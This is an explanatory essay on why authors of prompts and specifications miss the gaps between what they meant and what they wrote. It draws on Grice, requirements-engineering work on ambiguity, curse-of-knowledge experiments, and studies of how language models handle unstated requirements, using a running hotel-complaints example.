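# Why authors miss the gaps between what they meant and what they wrote in prompts and specifications

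## How can an instruction say something other than its author meant?

A prompt is natural-language text that instructs a language model. It can be one request typed into a chat window, or a system prompt of many pages that a company writes once and the model receives before every conversation. A specification is a document stating what a system must do. Programmers have built software from specifications for decades, and AI developers now write them for models too. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how each company wants its models to behave. Most of this writing is ordinary prose. *Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements Documents* (Berry, 2007) cites a 1990s estimate that about 90% of software specifications used only natural language and fewer than 1% used only a formal notation.

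The intended meaning of a prompt or specification is what its author wants the reader to do or understand. Its literal meaning is what the words support for a reader who has only the text. An intent gap is any difference between the two, including anything the author cares about but left out. Authors have trouble noticing these gaps because of what psychologists call the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of setting aside what you know when judging what someone without that knowledge will think.

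### What a speaker means and what a sentence means

The British philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) gave this distinction its best-known form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), he separated what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion, which depends entirely on what the speaker intends. Neale, in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, counts three items in Grice's scheme: what the sentence means, what the speaker said by uttering it, and what the speaker meant. What the speaker said is roughly the sentence with its pronouns and ambiguous words settled for the occasion, and it can still differ from what the speaker meant.

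In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is low on petrol, and someone answers that there is a station around the corner. The answer does not entail that the station is open, but the driver concludes that it is, since otherwise the answer would be irrelevant. That conclusion is not part of the sentence's meaning, because the speaker could add, without contradiction, that the station may be closed.

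Grice explained such inferences by a Cooperative Principle, the principle that each party contributes what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He placed more specific maxims under it, including to give as much information as the exchange needs and no more, to try to speak the truth, and to be relevant. The account fits situations where both parties share a goal and know they share it.

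It is normal for what someone means to differ from what their sentence means, and in conversation this mostly does no harm because listeners infer the intended meaning. People who write prompts rely on the same kind of inference, often without noticing, and language models do fill in a good deal. But a model can work only from the purpose it can infer, and the prompt may be its only evidence of that purpose.

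### One instruction, six readings

Suppose a hotel runs a language model over its guests' complaints once an hour, and the manager has written this instruction:

> Summarise all open complaints in one paragraph and only alert the duty manager to urgent ones.

Berry warns about both "all" and "only" in his teaching slides. His example for "all" is "All the lights in any room have a single on-off switch." This could mean one switch for the room or one for each light, depending on whether "all" or "a single" takes precedence. The manager's sentence can likewise mean that a single paragraph p covers every complaint c (∃!p ∀c), or that each complaint c has a single paragraph p that covers it (∀c ∃!p). With forty open complaints, the first reading produces one crowded paragraph, and the second produces forty if no two complaints share a paragraph. The second formula does allow sharing, which Berry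 lists as a third, more obscure reading of the light-switch sentence.

Berry's rule for "only" is that it belongs immediately before whatever it limits, but native English speakers tend to put it before the main verb regardless. "The spam filter only marks the e-mail it considers to be spam" can therefore mean that the filter marks such e-mail but does not delete it, that it marks no other e-mail, or both. In the hotel's instruction, "only" can limit the alerting, the duty manager or the urgent complaints.

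| Word | What the author may mean | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| all | One paragraph in total | Write one paragraph that covers all open complaints together. |
| all | One paragraph per complaint | Summarise each open complaint in its own paragraph. |
| only | Alerting is the one step to take | For an urgent complaint, alert the duty manager and take no other action. |
| only | Nobody else gets the alert | Alert the duty manager, and nobody else, to urgent complaints. |
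| only | No other complaint triggers an alert | Alert the duty manager to urgent complaints and to no others. |

The instruction has six readings, because "all" can be read in two ways and "only" in three, assuming "only" restricts one thing at a time. Suppose one guest reports a smell of gas and another a dripping tap. If "only" restricts the alerting, the model tells the duty manager about the gas and does nothing else, even if it could also have called the engineer. If "only" restricts the duty manager, the model doesn't tell the engineer about the gas, and the instruction doesn't cover the tap. If "only" restricts the urgent complaints, the model sends no alert about the tap.

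The manager almost certainly means the last of these, but by Berry's rule the sentence means the first. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003) point out in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* that two people understand each other if they both know the rule or both ignore it. The risk of misunderstanding rises when only one of them knows it.

Plurals cause the same trouble as "all". Berry compares saying that students enrol in six courses per term with saying that they enrol in hundreds. The grammar is identical, and only knowledge of universities tells a reader that six is the number for each student and hundreds the number for the whole student body. He recommends writing "each student" for a property of each one and keeping the plural for the group. Pronouns also cause trouble, because the writer knows what they refer to but the reader has to guess. Berry considers "This" at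 the start of a sentence the most insidious case, since it may refer to the previous noun, the previous sentence or the idea of a whole paragraph. If the manager had added "This must reach me by nine", "This" could mean the summary, the alerts or both. Adding a noun, as in "This summary", removes the ambiguity.

Berry uses the term "subconscious ambiguation" for a writer producing a phrase with a second reading without being aware of it, and "subconscious disambiguation" for a reader taking the first interpretation that comes to mind and believing it is the only one. Don Gause and Gerald Weinberg had described the reader's error in 1989, with the example of a client who asks for a means of protecting a small group of humans from a hostile environment. The client is thinking of an igloo, but the analyst immediately thinks of a space station and does not ask what the client meant because he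 does not notice another reading. Ribeiro argues in *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents* that ambiguities of this type are likely to remain after several inspections for this reason.

What follows from an ambiguity depends on who has noticed it. Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues, in *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering*, work through the four combinations using a requirement to do something "within a month":

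- If writer and reader both know that the phrase is loose, the programmer adds thirty days to today's date, and any reasonable version is correct.
- If only the writer knows, the programmer may build a full calendar with leap years, which is correct and a waste of effort.
- If only the reader notices, he may suppose that the writer accepts every reading, and pick a wrong one.
- If neither notices, the result is right only by luck, and the chance that everybody happens on the right reading falls with each further reader.

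### Five kinds of gap

A text is ambiguous, in the narrow sense, when it has two or more distinct readings, and the author repairs it by choosing one. The word "urgent" is vague instead, because it has a single meaning with no clear boundary. Berry and colleagues use the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall; no investigation will settle the question. An author can repair vagueness by drawing a line, for instance that a complaint is urgent if someone could be hurt or a guest cannot use their room. The line will be somewhat arbitrary, and Berry and colleagues warn that putting a number on a phrase like "fast response time" leaves doubt about whether the number captures what the client cared about.

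An instruction is underspecified when it leaves out something the author wants. The hotel manager's instruction omits two requirements. Guests' names must stay out of the summary, because it goes up on a screen in the staff room, and the duty manager should get one alert per complaint, not one every hour until somebody closes it. Neither requirement can be recovered by reinterpreting "all" or "only". Gervasi and colleagues distinguish underspecification from abstraction, where the writer deliberately leaves out a detail because any choice will do. For example, the manager does not care whether the paragraph has four sentences or six, so it is good practice to leave the length unspecified.

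Two instructions can each be clear and still conflict. Suppose the same prompt also contains the line "Send no messages to staff between midnight and six", and the guest smells gas at two in the morning. The model cannot obey both instructions. The author needs to say which one takes priority, but may not have realized they could conflict, because on most nights they don't.

The remaining kind of gap occurs when the author has not finished forming an intention. The manager might not know whether a loud party at eleven at night is urgent. Gervasi and colleagues found the same in interviews with software customers, who sometimes used a vague word for a concept they had not yet defined well in their minds.

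Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) explain in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* why this is common with prompts. The second of the seven stages in Donald Norman's standard model of how people use a machine is forming the intention, which interface research has mostly taken as given. The designer of a "Bold" button doesn't need to ask why the user wants bold type, but with a language model the intention is nearly everything the user supplies. Someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor" may leave out that Taylor is retiring, that five minutes is about right and that a joke about golf would go down well because they haven't yet thought about the toast in those terms. To do so they would have to work through the task in their head, which takes effort, so people often state only the goal. They then judge the result without a standard of their own and are liable to become attached to the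 first draft.

Subramonyam and Seifert (2025), in *Envisioning*, list three separate difficulties: knowing what the task should be, knowing how to give the instructions, and knowing what to expect from the model. Their theory draws on cognitive models of writing and problem solving and on records of people using generative AI, but it does not measure how often people write prompts before deciding what they want. It does identify a limit on even careful proofreading, because authors who have not settled on an intention have nothing to check the text against.

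Researchers disagree about the borders between the five. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) quotes the linguist Massimo Poesio's view that ambiguity is among the most important aspects of language and among the hardest to distinguish from related phenomena. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses "ambiguity" to cover vagueness as well, because the two are so often entangled. For example, "harmful" could mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and once an author has picked emotional harm, it is still unclear which cases count. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead distinguish requests with several valid interpretations, each leading to a complete answer, from requests that nobody can fulfil without further information. For an author, the labels matter less than the repair, which may be to choose a reading, specify which cases count, add a requirement, rank two instructions or work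 out what they want.

### Why the target is harmful ambiguity

A standard from the IEEE, an engineers' association, calls a specification unambiguous only if every requirement in it has exactly one interpretation. Berry and colleagues argue that no such specification exists, because some people will always understand a specification differently from others. A specification can still be useful if enough of the people who matter understand it well enough to build what most of them expect.

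The linguist Thomas Wasow's *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated* shows that the IEEE's ideal is far out of reach. In 1987 a computer parser found 455 grammatical structures for "List sales of the products produced in 1973 with the products produced in 1972". Much of the ambiguity comes from prepositional phrases. Each can attach to several earlier parts of the sentence, so the number of structures grows faster than any polynomial as phrases accumulate. People hardly notice this ambiguity, and they don't try very hard to avoid ambiguity when they speak. In experiments by Victor Ferreira and colleagues, one person described a picture to another. Speakers added a clarifying word 99% of the time when the display held two flying bats of different sizes, but only about 60% of the time when it held a baseball bat and a flying bat.

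Wasow argues that language is ambiguous because ambiguity is efficient. Speaking is slower than inferring, so a good language lets people leave out what the context already supplies. This works only when the hearer has that context. His examples of ambiguity causing trouble include road signs such as "Slow Children", which have little surrounding text to guide the reader. A system prompt can be in a similar position, since the model receives it without the meetings and e-mails that led up to it. Still, removing every ambiguity would be a poor use of an author's time. Gervasi and colleagues describe how people who try this put enormous effort into long, beautiful specifications for the simplest systems.

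It is sensible to target only the ambiguities that different readers in fact resolve differently. Chantree, Nuseibeh and colleagues, in a 2005 technical report on requirements, called these "nocuous", or harmful, to separate them from the innocuous kind. In Berry's slides, "All persons have a unique national insurance number" has the same structure as the sentence about light switches, but no reader imagines the whole population sharing one number. With the light switches, both arrangements are sensible and an electrician could wire either. The hotel's "all" and "only" are harmful ambiguities too.

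Pu and colleagues apply a similar test to AI agents. They delete information from well-specified tasks, run agents several times on each altered version, and compare the outcomes. A deletion is benign if every run still succeeds, divergent if some run succeeds but the outcomes vary, and outcome-critical if every run fails. Of 233 altered versions of office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign; the other 18 had turned into different, valid tasks. These proportions are weak evidence about ordinary prompts, since the method favours deletions that a model has rated as critical and hard to guess. A test that looks only for disagreement can miss some outcome-critical deletions, because readers can agree on the same wrong interpretation.

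Berry and colleagues repeat an example from David Parnas and co-authors, in which the requirement was to shut off the pumps if the water level in a tank stayed above 100 metres for more than four seconds. "Stayed above" could refer to the mean level over those seconds, the median, the root mean square or the minimum. The engineers assumed the minimum and saw no other possibility. In a tank with large, fast waves, every trough dips below 100 metres, so the water can rise dangerously high while the pumps keep running. Berry and colleagues admit that they had also assumed the minimum, even though they were writing a handbook on ambiguity at the time.

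## Why does knowing what you meant hide what you wrote?

In 1902 the House of Lords decided *Hilder v Dexter*, a dispute over a recent Companies Act. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Halsbury, wrote no judgment of his own because he had been largely responsible for the Act's wording. He explained that "the worst person to construe" a statute is its drafter, who is "very much disposed to confuse what he intended to do" with the effect of the language he used. Halsbury said the drafter may go on believing that the text carries out his intention just because he has that intention in mind.

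The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber brought the term "curse of knowledge" into research in 1989. In their experiments, one group forecast companies' earnings from older figures. A second group, who had seen the real earnings, tried to estimate the first group's forecasts. The second group could earn money by estimating well, but they could not ignore what they knew, and their estimates drifted towards the real earnings. Trading in a market reduced the bias by about half.

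The participants in those experiments hadn't written anything, but authors have a special form of the same difficulty because they already know what their text means. This is a version of the illusion of transparency, people's tendency to overestimate how well others can read what is in their minds. Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec, who popularised the term in 1998, found the illusion with feelings as well as meanings. Their participants tried to hide their disgust at an unpleasant drink and overestimated how many observers could detect it.

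### How the intention gets into the words

Boaz Keysar, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, ran many of the experiments on this illusion in language. In *Egocentric processes in communication and miscommunication* (2008), he separates two effects of private knowledge. The first is that people sometimes treat what they know as if others knew it too, which they can correct with effort. The second, which he calls construal and considers more insidious, is that private knowledge makes an ambiguous sentence seem unambiguous. People then think the sentence is clear in itself and no longer notice that it seems clear because of what they know.

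The hotel manager who writes "only alert the duty manager to urgent ones" has a gas leak and a dripping tap in mind and wants an alert about the gas leak alone. Because of that intention, the manager thinks of just one reading of "only", perhaps silently stressing "urgent", and doesn't notice choosing it. (When a reader does this, Berry calls it subconscious disambiguation.) The reading therefore seems to be a property of the words. When the manager later wonders whether somebody else will understand the sentence, they find it clear and conclude that any competent reader will too. The check is circular, because the sentence looks clear to the manager as a result of knowing what they meant.

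Keysar and Bridget Bly isolated the last of these steps in 1995, using idioms that modern English speakers no longer know. *Illusion of Transparency*, an online essay from Read the Sequences, describes how one group learned that "the goose hangs high" means that the future looks good, while another learned that it means the future looks gloomy. Each group then predicted that an uninformed listener would choose the meaning the group had just learned, although the words gave a stranger no reason to prefer either.

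An earlier study by Keysar did the same with an intention. Mark eats at a restaurant that June recommended, then leaves her a message calling the dinner "marvelous, just marvelous". June knows nothing else about the dinner. Among participants who knew the dinner had been bad, 59% thought June would detect sarcasm, compared with 3% of those who knew it had been good. When Keysar added that Mark wanted to hide his disappointment, participants expected June to take the message as sincere. In effect, they assumed that June would understand the message the way Mark intended.

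People can correct an egocentric reading, but only after making it, and the correction takes effort. Keysar, Nicholas Epley and Carey Morewedge ran an experiment in which a "director" sat across a table and told participants which objects to move. When the director said "Move the small truck", participants could also see an even smaller truck that was hidden from the director. Adults looked at the hidden truck as quickly as children did. After looking at it, children reached for it 51% of the time and adults 21%. In related experiments, people made more of these errors while remembering strings of numbers, and speakers under time pressure fell back on context that their listener did not share.

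The adults with the truck at least knew they had something to correct, because the experimenters had made it very clear that the director could not see the truck. An author who has thought of only one reading has no warning that anything needs correcting.

### How far expectation exceeds understanding

The best-known demonstration uses tapped songs rather than words. In her unpublished 1990 doctoral thesis at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to choose from 25 familiar songs and tap out the rhythm for a listener. The tappers expected listeners to name about 50% of the songs, but the listeners named about 3%. The tappers heard the tune in their heads as they tapped, while the listeners heard only the taps. We can't infer much about writing from the size of the gap, because a tapped rhythm leaves out nearly everything that identifies a song. But the tappers' failure to allow for the missing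 tune is the same construal that Keysar describes for sentences.

In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Keysar and Anne Henly tested whether speakers overestimate how well listeners understand them. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, described the experiment. Forty pairs of people, mostly undergraduates, sat facing each other. In each pair, the speaker had 12 sentences with an ambiguous structure, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", and four with an ambiguous word, such as "banks". The speaker tried to convey an assigned meaning of each sentence by voice, then turned away to avoid seeing the listener's face and judged whether the listener had understood.

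Read the Sequences reports that speakers thought they had been understood in 72% of cases, but listeners had understood them in 61%. Guessing between the two meanings would have given 50%. Speakers believed the meaning had come across in 46% of the cases where the listener had misunderstood, but doubted it in only 12% of the cases where the listener had understood.

Press accounts in the Maroon and by Schonwald, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reversed the 46% figure. They reported that when speakers thought the listener had understood, they were wrong nearly half the time. On the figures above, they were wrong about a quarter of the time (18 of 72 cases). Keysar's 2008 chapter gives 50%, which does not fit the other numbers either. The reading that fits the figures should still worry authors, because speakers missed nearly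 half of their own failures even though the experimenters had told them beforehand that every sentence was ambiguous.

Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues studied the same question in writing in *Egocentrism over E-Mail* (2005). In one of their five studies, students sent a partner a series of sarcastic and sincere statements, either by e-mail or as voice recordings, and the partner judged which were which. Senders expected their partners to get nearly 80% right in both media. The partners got roughly three quarters of the recordings right but only about 56% of the e-mails, little better than chance.

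Their fourth study changed how senders heard their own sentences. Before predicting the recipient's answers, senders read their statements aloud, some in the tone they intended and others in the opposite tone, so that a sarcastic remark sounded earnest. Those who used the intended tone were still overconfident, but those who used the opposite tone were not. Both groups knew what they had meant, and only the sound of the words differed. Of all these experiments, this one most directly supports the idea that an intention changes how a sentence seems to its author. The fifth study found a similar effect with written jokes. Senders who had watched a video of the jokes expected them to be better received by e-mail than senders who had only read them did, though recipients got the same text from both.

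Becky Lau, Keysar and colleagues ran a larger, preregistered version of the speech experiment in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022). They recruited 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers and gave them 12 phrases with four possible meanings each. "What have you been up to?", for example, could be an accusation of infidelity, a suspicion that the other person was planning a surprise, anger at someone for being half an hour late, or a plain question. The pairs sat back to back, the experimenters assigned a meaning at random, and both people had an incentive to succeed. Listeners picked the right meaning 44% of the time, but speakers believed the figure was 70%, and listeners believed it was 85%.

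The researchers then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese. These listeners identified 35% of the meanings, somewhat better than the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because some intonation carries across languages. They believed they had identified 65%. The Chinese speakers lowered their expectations for this audience, but only to 50%.

The raw percentages are hard to compare because the experiments differ in how often a listener can succeed by luck. Suppose a listener recognises the meaning in a share *k* of cases and guesses among *n* options in the rest. The success rate is then *s = k + (1 − k)/n*, so *k = (ns − 1)/(n − 1)*.

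| Experiment | Options (*n*) | Success expected by sender | Actual success | Recognition expected (*k*) | Actual recognition (*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keysar and Henly, speech | 2 | 72% | 61% | 44% | 22% |
| Kruger and colleagues, e-mail | 2 | about 78% | about 56% | about 56% | about 12% |
| Lau and colleagues, shared language | 4 | 70% | 44% | 60% | 25% |
| Lau and colleagues, no shared language | 4 | 50% | 35% | 33% | 13% |

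By this rough measure, senders expected to convey two to five times as much as they did. The calculation assumes that senders allowed for lucky guesses, and if they did not, the gap is wider.

### Is knowing the meaning enough to cause the illusion?

Keysar and Henly tested whether knowing the intended meaning was enough to produce the speakers' overestimate. They told 37 further participants what each speaker had meant, played them the recordings, and asked them to judge whether the listener had understood. These overhearers expected success in 56% of cases, slightly below the true figure of 61%.

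Something about being the speaker therefore adds to the error, and Keysar suggested several possible reasons. Speaking takes more mental effort than overhearing, which may leave speakers less attention for judging the result. Speakers also know which pauses and stresses they put in, so they may hear them as obvious. Keysar compared the effect to the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate how much one's own actions affect a chance outcome. For example, people prefer lottery tickets whose numbers they picked themselves, even when they could swap them for tickets with better odds, and onlookers do not share their optimism.

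In a 2010 study by Nicolas Fay, Andrew Page and Crystal Serfaty, speakers read ambiguous sentences aloud, with or without a listener, and then estimated how well the meaning had come across. They overestimated only when a listener was present. The curse of knowledge alone doesn't easily explain this, because the speaker knows the intended meaning in both situations. But people writing alone can be overconfident too, as senders in the e-mail studies were about recipients they could neither see nor hear.

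The simple account also has trouble explaining the listeners, who were not told the intended meaning but were more overconfident than the speakers in Lau and colleagues' study. Kruger and colleagues' e-mail recipients were overconfident too. Lau and colleagues conclude that the curse of knowledge may be one of several causes, along with a general overconfidence that arises because people seldom find out that they have misunderstood. Construal could still play a role on both sides. A listener who has settled on a reading, much like the author, has one meaning in mind, and the words seem to express it. On that view, overconfidence comes from having a single reading in mind, and it matters less whether that reading is correct.

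The overhearers' results do not rule out the curse of knowledge, however. The participants who learned the goose idiom, and those who knew about Mark's dinner, had not produced the words either, yet they expected an uninformed person to share their reading. The overhearers may have differed because they were judging somebody else's attempt at intonation and could hear how faint it was, whereas the idiom involved no such attempt. Most plausibly, knowledge gives an author the favoured reading, and authorship adds confidence that the words convey it.

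It remains uncertain how strong the curse is in general. Keysar cites an experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom (2007) in which adults estimated where a person with a false belief would look for an object. Adults who knew where the object was gave that place too high a probability. In 2014, Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated the experiment with much larger samples and found a considerably smaller effect. The overestimate by speakers has held up better. Lau and colleagues found it again in another language, with three times as many pairs.

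Mandarin speakers in the 2022 study, most of whom took part in Beijing, also overestimated their listeners' understanding, by 26 percentage points. An earlier experiment had suggested that they might be an exception. In 2007 Shali Wu and Keysar ran a version of the hidden-object game with students in Chicago. Most of the native English speakers became confused at least once by a block that the director could not see, but native Mandarin speakers almost never did. Wu and Keysar attributed this to a habit of attending to other people's perspectives, which they associated with collectivist cultures. Keeping track of what another person can see is apparently a different skill from noticing what one's own sentence fails to convey.

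### Which second readings do speakers notice?

The experimenters gave participants in these experiments the competing meanings, whereas an author normally has to discover the second reading. The 2005 experiments by Victor Ferreira, Robert Slevc and Erin Rogers with the flying bats and the baseball bat help explain why people discover some ambiguities much more easily than others.

Two flying bats of different sizes are similar in meaning, so a speaker about to describe one already has in mind an idea that fits both pictures, and adds "large" or "small" almost every time. A flying bat and a baseball bat share only the word. Thinking about the animal gives the speaker no reason to think about the sports equipment, and the clash arises only when the speaker turns the thought into a word. Speakers sometimes caught this kind of ambiguity in advance, but they avoided it consistently only when they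 had already called one object a "bat" and needed to name the other.

A hotel manager who knows that two duty managers work on Saturdays will probably write "the senior duty manager" without being reminded. Suppose the same manager writes "Treat complaints about large parties as urgent", meaning noisy celebrations. A reader could think "large parties" means large groups of guests. The manager will probably notice the ambiguity if they later need the word "parties" for groups in the same prompt. Otherwise, nothing in the act of writing brings the second meaning to mind.

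Ambiguous grammar is no easier to catch. Ferreira and Gary Dell examined sentences that begin "The woman knew you", which can continue "when you were a baby" or "were cute". In the second case, putting "that" after "knew" prevents an initial misreading. Keysar reports that speakers included or omitted "that" according to what was most available in their memory, regardless of the risk of misleading a listener. Similarly, he reports that speakers used intonation to separate two meanings whether or not the listener already had enough information to tell them apart.

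Keysar and Henly's speakers overestimated how clear they had been more often with ambiguous structures than with ambiguous words. According to Schonwald, Henly's explanation was that people realise tone of voice can't show which kind of "letter" a typist is trying to read, but they believed that a pause or a stress had shown who had the gun in "Angela killed the man with the gun". So even an author who has noticed that "only" could apply to several parts of a sentence may feel that the sentence, as they hear it, already shows which part they mean.

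These experiments concern words that are on the page, but omissions seem to have a similar origin. When people retell a story about a stabbing, they mention the weapon more often if it was an ice pick than if it was a knife. This helps listeners who would otherwise assume a knife, but Margaret Brown and Dell found that people did it just as much when the listener already knew what the weapon was. Keysar concludes that speakers leave out typical details because the details are obvious to the speakers themselves. The hotel manager could easily have left out the rule about guests' names for the same reason. Someone who has worked in hotels for years would take it for granted that a notice in the staff room doesn't name guests.

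The terms authors choose also depend partly on what comes easily to them. Regina Jucks and colleagues studied medical experts who answered patients' questions. The experts used just as much technical language when the patient wrote in plain words and the technical terms came from a source only the expert could see as when the patient had used the terms. Someone who writes a prompt with the company's internal handbook open is in a similar position.

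### From spoken sentences to written instructions

The percentages in these experiments do not carry over to prompts. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous phrases, assigned the meanings, and removed the context that usually shows which meaning is intended, so readers of an ordinary instruction should do much better than 44% or 61%. But Keysar and Henly's speakers knew that every phrase had several meanings, and so did Lau and colleagues'. Both teams suspect that people without this warning are even less likely to realise that somebody has misunderstood them. A prompt may well cause far fewer misunderstandings than the laboratory sentences did, while its author notices a smaller share of them.

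Lau and colleagues argue that their findings apply directly to communication without turn-taking, such as e-mails, notes and letters, and more tentatively to conversation, where people can ask questions and correct misunderstandings. A system prompt is also written without turn-taking. However, their evidence comes from speech, and they call for tests with writing. The e-mail studies partly fill that gap, but they measured whether readers could recognise sarcasm, which is rare in system prompts. The closest counterpart to sarcasm in an instruction is emphasis. A manager who hears "only alert the duty manager to *urgent* ones" has added a stress that the typed sentence lacks, and reading it with the stress on "duty manager" could well expose the other meaning. Reading the prompt in a different tone would not reveal that the rule about guests' names is missing.

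Vivian Chang and colleagues (2010) provide better evidence on missing or misplaced content, from a study of hospital interns handing over their patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern did not identify the piece of information that the departing intern considered most important. Both sides still rated the handovers highly. These were professionals passing on instructions and facts, not trying to convey tone, and they could ask each other questions.

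Familiarity makes people more confident without necessarily making them clearer. UChicago News' *Couples sometimes communicate no better than strangers, study finds* describes an experiment by Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues in which spouses understood speakers no better than strangers did, but speakers were more confident of being understood by their spouses. Sixty students also overestimated how well they communicated with friends. Savitsky (2011) accepts that friends often do see things alike and that relying on shared information can work well, but the danger is that people overestimate how much they share. Wu and Keysar found that the more information two people already shared, the more often the speaker confused the listener about something new. This could affect an author who discusses a task with colleagues for weeks and then writes it down for them, since they will already know most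 of what the text says and the new parts will be easy to underexplain.

A reader's confidence is a poor guide to whether they understood. Keysar and Henly's listeners were as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood. In the 2022 study, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.17 for listeners and 0.23 for speakers judging their listeners. When both people spoke Mandarin, they both thought the message had come across in 61% of exchanges. They were wrong in 48% of those, so nearly three exchanges in ten ended in a misunderstanding that neither person had reason to bring up.

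## How does a language model read what the author left open?

Suppose the hotel manager runs the complaints prompt as it stands. The summary arrives in complete, polite sentences, in English and without a greeting, although the manager asked for none of this. A strictly literal reader would have had no basis for these choices, but a language model can base them on its training. It has learned from an enormous amount of text what usually follows what, and its developer has then trained it further on examples and ratings of good answers. That training determines whatever a prompt leaves open. The output usually doesn't show which parts came from the author's words and which from the training.

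Language models may process ambiguity and underspecification differently. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, trained very small models on recipes and children's stories in which they had merged pairs of words. "Structalade" replaced the unrelated words "structure" and "marmelade", while "papango" replaced the related words "mango" and "papaya". Inside the trained models, merged words like "structalade" took on one sense or the other depending on context, but those like "papango" stayed general. If large models work the same way, which nobody has shown, they settle on one meaning of "large parties" in the hotel's prompt early on, much like a person who sees only one reading, but leave a missing requirement open until they have to settle it in the output.

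### Requirements that nobody stated

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet a requirement that the prompt omits. They chose three jobs that companies give to models: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. They used a model to collect candidate requirements from published prompts, imagined failures and real mistakes in models' outputs. Three people picked the ones they thought important, and the researchers kept 20 for each job. Every test prompt stated ten of the 20, in rotation, so each requirement appeared in half of the prompts. A short program or a second model checked the outputs against all 20 requirements, stated or not. The second model's verdicts matched human judgment 95.6% of the time in a sample the researchers checked by hand.

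Leaving a requirement out lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the models still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did this most often for format requirements (70.7% of cases), such as opening with a short summary, and least often for requirements that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as a travel adviser's duty to warn about the weather.

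People leave out what seems obvious to them, and a model's defaults cover what is obvious to nearly everybody. The dangerous omissions are therefore requirements that are obvious only within a trade or a company, or that matter only occasionally. Developers don't seem good at judging which requirements a model will meet by default. Without being told, models met 65.2% of the requirements that Yang and colleagues took from existing prompts, so developers had written down many that were unnecessary.

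Both requirements missing from the hotel's prompt are the dangerous kind. The rule about guests' names depends on where the summary goes, which the model doesn't know. The rule about one alert per complaint matters only when an urgent complaint is still open an hour later.

### Why a gap can stay hidden for months

A model that fills a gap today may not fill it after an update. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3. For 5.9% of unstated requirements, performance fell by more than 20% from one version to another, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. OpenAI released the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o under the same name, but when the prompt didn't ask for output that was easy to skim, the August version was 48% less likely to produce it. Changes elsewhere in the prompt also made performance vary, more than twice as much for unstated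 requirements as for stated ones.

The author of such a prompt has no reason to look for the problem, since the text hasn't changed and used to work. Checking a few outputs is unlikely to reveal it either. Let *p* be the chance that one output exposes the gap. It is the product of three chances: that the requirement applies to that input, that the model violates it, and that the author notices. If outputs are independent, the number *N* that the author must read to find the gap with probability *q* is

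*N = log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)*.

Yang and colleagues give the example of a requirement that applies to 20% of inputs and that the model violates half the time, in ways nobody could overlook. Then *p* is 0.1, and the author must read 29 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. The hotel's repeated alerts would be harder to find. Suppose an urgent complaint carries over from the previous hour in 5% of hours, the model repeats the alert in half of those hours, and the manager recognises half of the repeats as a fault in the prompt. Then *p* is 0.0125 and *N* is 239, or about ten days of hourly summaries. The curse of knowledge lowers the manager's recognition rate, because a manager who is sure the prompt is clear will probably blame the repeat on something else.

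### Why stating everything doesn't solve it

Writing down every requirement can make a model less likely to meet each one. When Yang and colleagues stated a single requirement in a prompt, models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, such as a rule that made descriptions easier to skim and other rules about format. But GPT-4o's performance on "use analogies and examples" dropped by 81.3% without any evident conflict.

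Two automatic tools for rewriting prompts gave inconsistent results. The researchers did better with two tools of their own, which scored each requirement separately and raised performance by 4.8 points on average. One of these only chose which requirements to state and which to leave to the model's defaults. It shortened prompts by more than 40%, but most of its benefit came from product descriptions, where performance rose by 8.7 points, compared with 1.9 on code explanations and 0.7 on travel advice.

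The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models can follow longer lists of instructions, which weakens the argument against stating every requirement more than it weakens the finding about defaults. But authors still can't state requirements they haven't thought of.

More detail can even do harm, at least in programming. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) altered the descriptions of programming problems and tested ten models on them. Removing one constraint from the short descriptions in the HumanEval benchmark lowered the share of correct programs by 11.8 points on average. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems also include input formats and worked examples, the same change lowered it by 0.9 points.

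That average is small because large changes in both directions partly cancel out. On LiveCodeBench, deleting a constraint broke 387 correct solutions and fixed 294 incorrect ones. In one problem about travelling between cities, the description gave an upper limit for the length of a road, and a note beside the example warned about numbers growing too large. The model used the longest single road where it needed the longest route. When the limit was removed, it chose the right method. Akli and colleagues suggest that certain words and numbers call up a memorised solution to a different problem, and that vaguer wording breaks the association.

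Their explanation rests on reading individual cases. Each model also had only one attempt at each version of a problem, so almost any change of wording will turn some failures into successes. The study's totals suggest that typing errors alone repaired nearly 300 solutions and broke somewhat more. The results are not a reason to write vaguely, since deletions still broke more programs than they repaired.

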